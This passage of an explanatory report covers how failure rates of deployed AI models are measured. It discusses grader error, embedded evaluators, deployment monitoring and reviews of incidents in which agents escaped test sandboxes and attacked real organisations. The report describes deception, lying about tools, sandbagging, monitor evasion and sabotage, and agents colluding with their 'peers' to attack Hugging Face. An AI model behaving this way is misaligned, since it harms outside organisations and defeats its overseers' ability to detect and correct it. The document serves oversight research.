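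Comparing similar models is also difficult. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better and were right 63.9% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. More encouragingly, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at a similar rate in the WildChat replays and in real use. This behaviour first appeared long after people had written those conversations, so old prompts can expose at least some new failures.

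### Grading without the reasoning trace

The researchers also had the grader assess the replies without seeing the model's reasoning, to approximate an outsider's position. The grader could still see tool calls and the final answer.

| Source | Models | Average error with reasoning | Average error without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
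| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 | 3.6 times | 4.0 times |

These figures cover only the categories of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, not disallowed content. For the three models in the paper, the difference was not statistically significant. The loss was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. To catch this failure, a grader has to know that the model had doubts it didn't pass on, and those doubts often appear only in its reasoning.

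Even without the reasoning, the test probably shows the best results an outside evaluator could get. OpenAI generated the replies with the same safety software it uses in its product and graded them with instructions it had already validated. An outsider would have to write new graders and either reproduce ChatGPT's standing instructions and tools or do without them. The replay environment already caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts, and an outsider's environment would probably differ more from the real product.

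An outsider also can't measure the error without the company's real rates. Nobody has published such a check for models from other companies. Williams and colleagues warn that WildChat may predict OpenAI's models especially well because the dataset's conversations came from users of older OpenAI models.

### Larger errors for agents

Six of the 19 categories relate most closely to agents. They include calculator hacking, lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work is finished. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the other 13.

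An error factor can't be smaller than 1, which means a perfect estimate, so that figure implies that the agent-related errors averaged at least 37. These six categories are among the eight categories of misaligned behaviour, whose average error was only 3.6, so the two averages must be of different kinds. The most likely explanation is that a few enormous errors dominate the 37, while the 3.6 comes from a method that gives extreme values less weight. If so, a typical estimate for these categories was less than 37 times worse, but an evaluator couldn't know in advance which estimates would be badly wrong.

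WildChat's makeup fairly clearly explains the gap. About two-thirds of its chats have no more than two user messages, and almost none involve long tasks with tools. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agents do less of the work than in Codex. WildChat might therefore be even worse at predicting failures in Codex, but Sheahan and Carroll did not test this.

### Do different tests rank models the same way?

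Anyone can run any model on WildChat, so evaluators can use it to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 then flagged anything in the replies that it judged misaligned, without a fixed list of categories.

Eleven of these models also appeared in a chart of scores from Anthropic's Petri tool. Sheahan and Carroll compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For *n* models without ties, it is

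1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two lists. The result was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both lists. Both numbers fit a case in which one model is two places out and two others are one place out. The squared differences then add up to 6, and 1 − 36/1,320 is 0.973.

The agreement is surprising because the tests are so different. Petri uses invented situations to test for behaviour such as deceiving people or undermining oversight, while 3% of the WildChat sample consists of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right.

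The first is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, an evaluator could learn something about rare, serious failures from realistic data that is easy to collect.

The second, more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores depend heavily on common faults, such as inventing facts, following instructions badly or agreeing to too much. Both tests would then measure general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. Evaluators could check this by removing the common faults from the Petri scores and seeing whether the rankings still match.

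Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will match even when the improvements have separate causes. Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce this problem, but 11 models are too few to do this well. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates.

Another doubt is that GPT-5.4, the judge, might be biased towards OpenAI's models because it shares policies and training methods with them, even though it wasn't told which model had written each reply. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking of all 15 models with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, and only five of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 could have the same bias. The match with Petri is somewhat better evidence against a strong bias, since Anthropic researchers produced those scores. A judge from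 a third company would be a more direct check.

Whatever explains the agreement, it is about how the models rank, not how often they fail. If every model failed 100 times as often in Petri as on WildChat, the rank correlation would still be 1. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overstated those models' failure rates, but models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

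### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It argues that embedded evaluators can investigate more deeply while keeping the company's information more secure.

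Anthropic moved first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material.

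The most important restriction for estimating prevalence is on customer data, which Reuters reports is off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists customer data among what Anthropic can redact from publications, which would be a weaker restriction. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) supports the stricter account, reporting that staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

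OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November. Their tasks and access differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Relevant access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | Check whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
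| Transluce | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Model internals |

Some of this work had not begun when OpenAI announced it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce gives early December as the start of its six-week pilot and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six.

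Critics say these terms fall short of the commitment that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow access, that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's commitment.

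An evaluator's independence depends on its business ties to the company as well as its access. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for assessments, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

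### Checking a claim about prevalence

Suppose a company claims that a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies. To check this, an evaluator would need to draw a random sample from all the traffic the claim covers. If the company chose the conversations, or provided only those its monitors had flagged, the evaluator couldn't estimate how many failures the rest of the traffic contained.

With a random sample of 100,000 replies, the evaluator would expect five failures if the claim were true. Ten or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the evaluator could treat ten or more as strong evidence that the claimed rate is too low. This check would detect a true rate of 15 per 100,000 about 93% of the time, but a true rate of 10 per 100,000 only about 54% of the time. The evaluator would need more replies to detect smaller understatements reliably.

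The evaluator would also need the reasoning traces and tool results for those replies, the company's grading instructions, and the freedom to use a different grader. People should relabel some of the replies the grader passed as well as those it flagged. The evaluator would need to know which model, standing instructions and safeguards were in use for each reply, and which kinds of traffic the company had left out.

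None of the four tasks OpenAI has announced involves sampling customers' conversations in this way. METR's sample from the reinforcement learning run could support a real estimate of prevalence per training attempt. But the tasks in training differ from what users ask for, so the rate might be very different after release.

A company could let evaluators check its rates without showing them private conversations. The evaluators could write the sampling program and the grader, have the company run both on its data, and receive only the counts. They could add transcripts with known failures to test whether the grader catches them. They would still have to trust the company to run the program on all the relevant data, unless they could inspect its systems. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies instead check public collections of conversations against their private data, so that outsiders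 can use the collections.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to state that no model ever tried to undermine its controls during use inside the company. This claim is even harder to support because it requires a prevalence of exactly zero. No sample could prove that, though a single confirmed attempt would be enough to disprove it.

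If Apollo Research read 10,000 randomly chosen internal runs and found no attempts, the upper limit on the rate of attempts would be 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. In a company with 1 million such runs, that would allow up to 300 attempts. If Apollo's reviewers recognised only half the attempts they read, the limit would double to 600.

Reading every run the company's monitors flagged wouldn't settle the question either, because monitors miss some misbehavior. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new ways to evade it.

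Publication limits could also keep a confirmed failure from the public. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

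## Monitoring after release

After releasing a model, a developer can count its failures in real use instead of relying on earlier forecasts. Counting is difficult when failures are rare, because most of the cases a grader flags can be false alarms.

### Making an estimate from live traffic

A prevalence estimate takes six steps:

1. Define the failure, the unit and the period.
2. Draw a random sample from all the traffic that the estimate should cover.
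3. Have a grader, usually an AI model, label every item in the sample.
4. Have people check some of the labels, including some on items that the grader passed.
5. Use those checks to correct the rate for grader error.
6. Report the corrected rate with an interval that reflects both the sample size and the uncertainty about the grader.

The definition in the first step has to specify whether a harmful reply counts if a filter blocks it before the user sees it. OpenAI counts such replies in its estimates for GPT-5.5, so it expects users to receive fewer violations than estimated.

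The human checks in the fourth step can be wrong too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that looked for factual errors in replies. People who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

An alarm, by contrast, is meant to find suspicious cases so that someone can act on them, and it works best when it covers all traffic. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company looks for signs of misalignment in all outside use of the model that involves tools. Such a system could catch a failure that occurs once in 10 million runs, which a random sample of 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss.

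Dividing the number of alarms by the number of runs doesn't give the failure rate, because the result changes whenever someone adjusts the alarm's threshold and leaves out every failure the alarm doesn't recognise. User complaints don't give the rate either. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations that users flagged as containing errors, and says that these aren't representative of its traffic. A developer can use an alarm to estimate the failure rate through stratified sampling, by also reading a random sample of the runs that didn't set it off.

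### Correcting for grader error

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that a grader flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, then

flagged rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers real failures and the second covers false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

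Epidemiologists, who use the same formula for imperfect diagnostic tests, call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. A sample of 100,000 replies contains about 100 failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,900 acceptable replies, which adds about 500 false alarms. The flagged rate is about 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flags are real. For a failure that occurs in 10% of replies, the same grader would flag 9.45% of replies, and about 95% of its flags would be real.

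With the right sensitivity and specificity, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But for a rare failure, the evaluator has to know the specificity very precisely. If the flagged rate is 0.59%, these are the results for different assumptions:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | −0.01% |
| 99.45% | 0.04% |
| 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 99.55% | 0.16% |
| 99.6% | 0.21% |

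An error of a tenth of a percentage point can double the estimate or make it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. An evaluator who thought the sensitivity was 80% instead of 90% would still get 0.11%.

Measuring the grader's specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. Even if people confirmed 10,000 replies as acceptable and ran the grader on them, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would still run from zero to about 0.26%.

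It takes far less work to have people read the 590 flagged replies. If they confirm 90 as failures, the estimate no longer depends on the grader's specificity, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated 100 failures in 100,000 replies. If that sensitivity was measured on 200 known failures, of which the grader caught 180, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.08% to 0.12%. The main remaining doubt is whether the known failures are as hard to catch as those in live traffic.

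### Deception in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published several rates of deception, counting a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For the GPT-5 system card, an AI monitor read the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, the previous reasoning model, and 2.1% from a nearly final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

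OpenAI used an internal dataset to estimate the monitor's recall at 84% and its precision, the share of flags that are real, at 81%. Precision depends on how common failures are in the data. The grader in the worked example has a precision of 15% when the failure rate is 0.1% and 95% when it is 10%. If more than about a tenth of the conversations in OpenAI's dataset were deceptive, the monitor wrongly flagged over 2.1% of the honest replies in it. That would exceed the total share of GPT-5's traffic that was flagged, so the dataset's error rates could not apply to that traffic.

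If instead 5% of the dataset was deceptive and the error rates do carry over, the corrected rates would be about 4.5% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5. The rate for o3 would then be 3.5 times the rate for GPT-5. The ratio between the flagged rates is only 2.3 because false alarms add about the same amount to both.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported rates for GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking. The live figures come from A/B tests before the general release of GPT-5.2. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time. The same card has results from constructed tests:

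| Where OpenAI measured deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts resembling traffic that had drawn deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions about a missing image, with a strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Deception in live traffic fell almost fivefold, while the deception rate on questions about missing images more than doubled. OpenAI found that some of these questions required an answer in a set format, such as a single integer, and GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of reporting that the image was missing. That is a real fault, but few users can be encountering it if the overall rate is 1.6%.

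Constructed tests can also exaggerate an improvement. Between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, deception about missing images fell from 87% to 9% in a constructed test, while deception in live traffic fell by just over half. For sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, the test and live results were similar. Between GPT-4o and the main GPT-5 model, the test score fell by 64%, while prevalence in a random sample of live responses from early A/B tests fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

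### Comparing published rates

These four measurements differ in unit, sample and grader:

| Source | Failure | Sample | Grader | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deception by GPT-5 Thinking | Responses in representative conversations | AI monitor that reads the reasoning | 2.1% |
| OpenAI | Deception by GPT-5.2 Thinking | A/B-test traffic | AI monitor that reads the reasoning | 1.6% |
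| Williams and colleagues | Lying about tools by GPT-5.4 | About 700,000 responses | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.21% |
| Sharma and colleagues | User has taken on a distorted belief | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations | AI model | 0.048% |

Even two rates for the same model can differ. Williams and colleagues tracked eight kinds of dishonesty or poor conduct in GPT-5.2's production traffic, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. Their rates add up to 0.95%, so at most 0.95% of responses had one or more of these failures. The system card's rate for the same model is 1.6%. The two studies used different samples and somewhat different definitions, so the gap doesn't mean that either is wrong, but it shows that a rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

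Sharma and colleagues' disempowerment study at Anthropic found a rate of 0.048%, but the narrow interval around that rate doesn't allow for grader error. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 2,000 acceptable conversations, false alarms alone could account for the entire rate.

The same problem affects OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its own employees use. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI monitors every internal run in full, including the model's reasoning. This removes sampling error but leaves grader error. In the replays of past coding tasks, for example, the monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 1,600 would produce that rate even if the model never misbehaved. The flags are more useful for finding individual cases to investigate, and for comparing models if the monitor is equally accurate on each of them.

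### Users in distress and failures on hard prompts

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This measures how often the situation arises, not how often the model fails in it. OpenAI's tests provide a failure rate that seems to fit the same situation, with GPT-5.2 Thinking giving unsafe replies to 8.5% of the mental-health prompts described in OpenAI's update. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.006%, or about six in 100,000 users receiving an unsafe reply each week.

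That product isn't a valid estimate. The test prompts are deliberately hard, so the 8.5% is probably much higher than the failure rate in typical conversations with these users. The units also don't match. The 8.5% is a rate per reply, so the product would be too low for users who send many messages.

Counting messages instead of users corrects the units, but the estimate is still wrong. OpenAI found the same signs in 0.01% of messages, and multiplying that by the 8.5% failure rate gives 0.85 failures per 100,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give a production rate of about 3.5 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2's mental-health failures. That is four times as high as the estimate, even though the hard prompts behind the 8.5% should have made the estimate too high.

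The two rates may differ for several reasons. The October figure covers ChatGPT as a whole, while the production rate covers only the Thinking model. The production grader also flags replies that reinforce paranoid beliefs, which may not have counted as signs of psychosis or mania. Finally, both rates are so low that fewer than three false alarms per 100,000 replies would explain the entire difference.

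OpenAI uses a fixed factor to convert the score on one of its tests into an estimate of bias in normal use. The test measures whether a model gives more stereotyped replies depending on whether a user's name is typically male or female. It has over 600 prompts, chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and OpenAI divides the score by ten. A factor like this may suit GPT-4o-mini, the older model that OpenAI used to choose the prompts, but be wrong for later models. For GPT-5.2's mental-health failures, the ratio between the hard prompts and production is about 2,400.

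To get a failure rate it could properly multiply by the 0.01%, OpenAI would have to grade the model's replies to a random sample of the messages that show these signs.

### Drift within a release

A rate measured after release describes only the weeks the developer sampled. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against GPT-5.4 rates from the second and third weeks after the model's release. For earlier models, they found that rates typically varied more within one release than between releases.

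Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The researchers had about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. A failure with a constant rate of 50 per 100,000 would produce about seven cases in an average week. Over 14 weeks, the weekly count would typically range from about three to 12, so the highest weekly rate would be about four times the lowest even if the underlying rate never changed. Chance would matter even more for rarer failures. The researchers dropped weeks with unusually small samples, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

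The real failure rate can drift when developers revise the standing instructions or connect new tools, or when news events and the school calendar change what people ask. A change in privacy settings may alter which conversations can be sampled, so the measured rate can shift even if the real one doesn't.

The measuring process can also drift. OpenAI warns of changes over time in its processing and grading systems, as well as in the traffic. A simple safeguard would be to keep a fixed set of old transcripts and regrade them whenever the grader or the processing changes. If the measured failure rate on those transcripts changes, the cause is the measuring process rather than the model.

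A/B tests avoid much of the problem when comparing models, because both models serve users during the same weeks. But they can't show whether the new model's failure rate will hold in its fourth month. For that, a developer has to keep sampling and publish the sampling dates along with the rate.

### Misalignment that spreads during deployment

In ordinary drift, each failure is assumed to happen separately. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that one failure could cause others, so a model that almost always behaves well at release could later misbehave widely.

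A model might adopt a harmful goal only in rare situations that tests don't reproduce, such as a very ambitious task with real resources. It might then leave traces in a shared codebase or on the internet, and other copies might read them and continue the behaviour. An agent with an ambitious long-term goal would also have a reason to spread it deliberately, since more copies pursuing it would make success more likely. It might change other agents' memory files or standing instructions, or tamper with the servers that run the model.

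Redwood Research argues that a behaviour can spread after release even though a model doesn't remember anything from one conversation to the next, because changing what the model reads may be enough to change how it behaves. Its main real example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The trait spread because Grok could read its own earlier public posts. This was a public embarrassment and far less dangerous than a hidden plan would be, but it shows that a model's output can reinforce the behaviour that produced it.

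The post calls this the most plausible near-term route to consistent, deliberate misbehaviour, partly because a model that develops the goal only after release can pass its tests without deceiving anyone. But the post considers this quite unlikely for current models, because they aren't reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning.

A failure rate measured at release could be out of date within weeks if misaligned runs cause new ones. Suppose that one agent run in a million is misaligned at release and that the share doubles every week. After ten weeks it would be about 1 in 1,000, and after 14 weeks about 1.6%. A sample of 100,000 runs from the first week would probably contain no cases at all. If each misaligned run instead caused half a new one on average, the chain would die out, and the total number of cases would only double. The early sample could not distinguish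 between these two scenarios, because it does not measure how many new cases each case causes.

Continued sampling would eventually reveal the growth. Sampling 10,000 random runs a week would give about a 92% chance of finding at least one case within eight weeks. An alarm that covers all runs could find cases much earlier, if it recognised them, and investigators could then check whether the affected agents had shared files or messages. A chain of cases, each leading to the next, would be much more worrying than a larger number of unconnected ones.

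Among the company reports that Redwood Research examined, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread for a particular model. Anthropic argued in part that Mythos was too poor at careful, covert planning to escape notice. Redwood Research largely agrees but expects this argument to stop holding soon. It also rejects the argument that the next model will be safe because earlier deployments saw no spread, since the next model will be more capable. It recommends that developers assess in their risk reports whether a model's motives stay stable throughout deployment. A developer could support such an assessment by publishing repeated measurements instead of a single rate from the first weeks.

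### What monitoring misses

A developer can only measure failures in the traffic it can sample, and OpenAI's ChatGPT data left out several kinds of use. Suppose the excluded uses make up 30% of traffic and the monitored traffic has a failure rate of 0.1%. If the excluded traffic has ten times that failure rate, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1%, or 0.37%. Sampling more of the monitored traffic would not reveal the higher rate.

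Private deployments leave an even larger gap in monitoring. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer never sees the conversations. A published failure rate for the developer's own chatbot doesn't cover those copies, which may run with different instructions and without the usual filters.

A monitor catches a smaller share of misbehaviour when models conceal it, and the drop may be larger for some models than for others. Many of the graders discussed here rely on a model's written reasoning to detect dishonest replies. In a section added to the GPT-5.2 card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was somewhat less revealing than GPT-5's. The decline was among the clearest on tests of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the monitor missed what appeared to be real cases.

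This matters when the difference between two measured rates is small. If the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 84% of GPT-5's deceptive replies, a drop in sensitivity to 64% would lower the flagged rate from 2.1% to 1.6% with no change in behaviour. Sensitivity would have to drop from 84% to below 18% to explain alone the fall from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so most of that improvement is probably real.

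The same doubt applies to Astra, which received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. If the two models misbehaved equally often but the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's failures, Astra would still receive half as many flags. OpenAI points out that the evasion happened largely under instruction, and that Astra also respected security limits better in its other alignment tests. Those tests make a real improvement more likely, but they can't show what share of Astra's failures the monitor catches in ordinary work.

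Some harms don't appear in the transcript. A coding agent may introduce a security flaw that an attacker exploits a year later, and a user may act on bad medical advice long after closing the chat. Emotional dependence can build up over months of conversations, so a grader that labels one reply at a time may miss it. To count such harms, a developer would have to follow up with users, retest the code later, or trace reported incidents back to the conversations that caused them.

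## Reviews of real incidents

After a serious incident, investigators can go back through the transcripts and count the runs that went wrong in the same way. Anthropic, AISI and METR each published such a review in the summer of 2026, after AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. Each review gives a count of failures and a count of runs or agents, and dividing the first by the second gives something that looks like a failure rate.

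### Three counts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. These make up three incidents, because in four of them the model attacked the same company. The models were doing hacking exercises on fictional networks. Their prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

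AISI had seven models attempt a security challenge in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

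| Review | Failures | Out of | Raw fraction | 95% interval if trials were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 runs | 141,006 reviewed test runs | 0.0043% | 0.0016% to 0.0093% |
| AISI | 10 runs | 122 test runs | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |
| METR | About 700 agents | About 1,200 agents exchanging messages | 58% | Not meaningful |

AISI's 19 actions don't belong in the calculation, because one run can contain several. The three denominators count very different things, so the fractions can't be compared directly. Taken at face value, they would imply that OpenAI's agents attack real organisations nearly 14,000 times as often as Claude does.

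### Opportunity as the denominator

A run without a failure is evidence of good behaviour only if the model could have failed. A model in a sealed environment can't attack a real company, and a model that quickly solves its exercise has little reason to attack one. The most informative denominator is therefore the number of runs that gave the model an opportunity to fail. The raw fraction of runs with a failure is the share of runs with such an opportunity multiplied by the failure rate in those runs, which is one *f* × *r* term in the weighted sum for prevalence.

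In all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs, the model may have had internet access, but the incidents also depended on other conditions. In two of the three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target, and in one of those, the fictional company also shared its name with a real one. Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs with these features. The failure rate given a comparable opportunity would be 0.6% if 1,000 runs offered one and 30% if only 20 did.

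Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, so every run gave the model an opportunity to do so. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. If models had also failed at 80% of the opportunities in the real runs, the six failures would have come from only seven or eight opportunities among the 141,006 runs. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

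Adding runs in which a model had no opportunity to misbehave makes it look safer. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, and had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first automated scan passed over 98% of them because they lacked signs of internet access. The wider search found no other case as severe, so the raw fraction fell from 1 in 23,500 to about 1 in 69 million, even though the models' behavior had not changed.

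All 122 runs in AISI's test had internet access, but the opportunity for unsanctioned actions still varied. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The 8.2% also depends on which models AISI ran most. GPT-5.6 Sol was used in one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, so Mythos 5 must have been used in the other nine. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and it had taken unsanctioned actions at the same rate, about 26 runs would have contained them.

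For the attack on Hugging Face, the failure rate changes with the group of agents:

- **All agents launched.** OpenAI started at least tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, about 3.5% joined the attack, and if there were more, the share was lower.
- **Agents that used the message board.** About 58% joined.
- **Agents already active on the board at least four hours before the attack.** There were 533 of these, and over 90% joined.

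The last group had the clearest opportunity, so the 90% is the best estimate of how these agents behave once others invite them into an attack. That figure doesn't measure how often agents would find such a board. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given an impossible task by mistake, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks may be impossible. METR's main set of transcripts covers agents that had contact with the board, so it can't show how agents that didn't behaved.

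None of these denominators represents ordinary use. All three organisations had turned off safeguards against hacking that normally accompany released models. Anthropic says the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it analysed in depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that security tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

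### Runs that influence each other

The intervals in the table assume that each run is a separate trial. Anthropic's incidents all occurred in exercises from one outside partner, with internet access left open by mistake. If we count three incidents instead of six runs, the rate is 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2. Even this interval does not account for the shared setup. If the partner had closed the connection, there would probably have been no incidents, even though the models' tendency to attack would have been the same.

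In AISI's test, one run could affect another. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so the ten runs don't represent ten independent decisions to misbehave.

The OpenAI agents influenced each other far more. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose rapidly to over 90%. If that agent had failed, far fewer might have joined, even if the agents' inclinations were the same. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but wanted to help their "peers", a motive that an agent working alone would not have.

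The design effect used for similar benchmark prompts shows that 1,200 such agents may provide little independent evidence. If the correlation between their decisions were only 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 1,199 × 0.1, or about 121, and the effective sample size would be about ten. The correlation was probably higher, but one attack by one group isn't enough to estimate it. METR's investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

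### How the incidents came to light

Incident counts depend on where and how people look (detection bias). Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January, but the company didn't find it until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

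Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it doesn't give the sample's size. A 1% sample would have had only a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 52% chance. A report of no incidents in June would therefore have been weak evidence that there were none.

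In the review, Anthropic also searched specifically for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment, as OpenAI's agents had. Its first search missed a batch of transcripts that included the January incident. The wider search in September found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that misses about half of all incidents could still have found all four. Those four may also have been easier to find than others.

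An AI reviewer can adopt the tested model's mistaken view of what that model is doing. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. METR had a similar problem when it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. It reports that Sol often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time.

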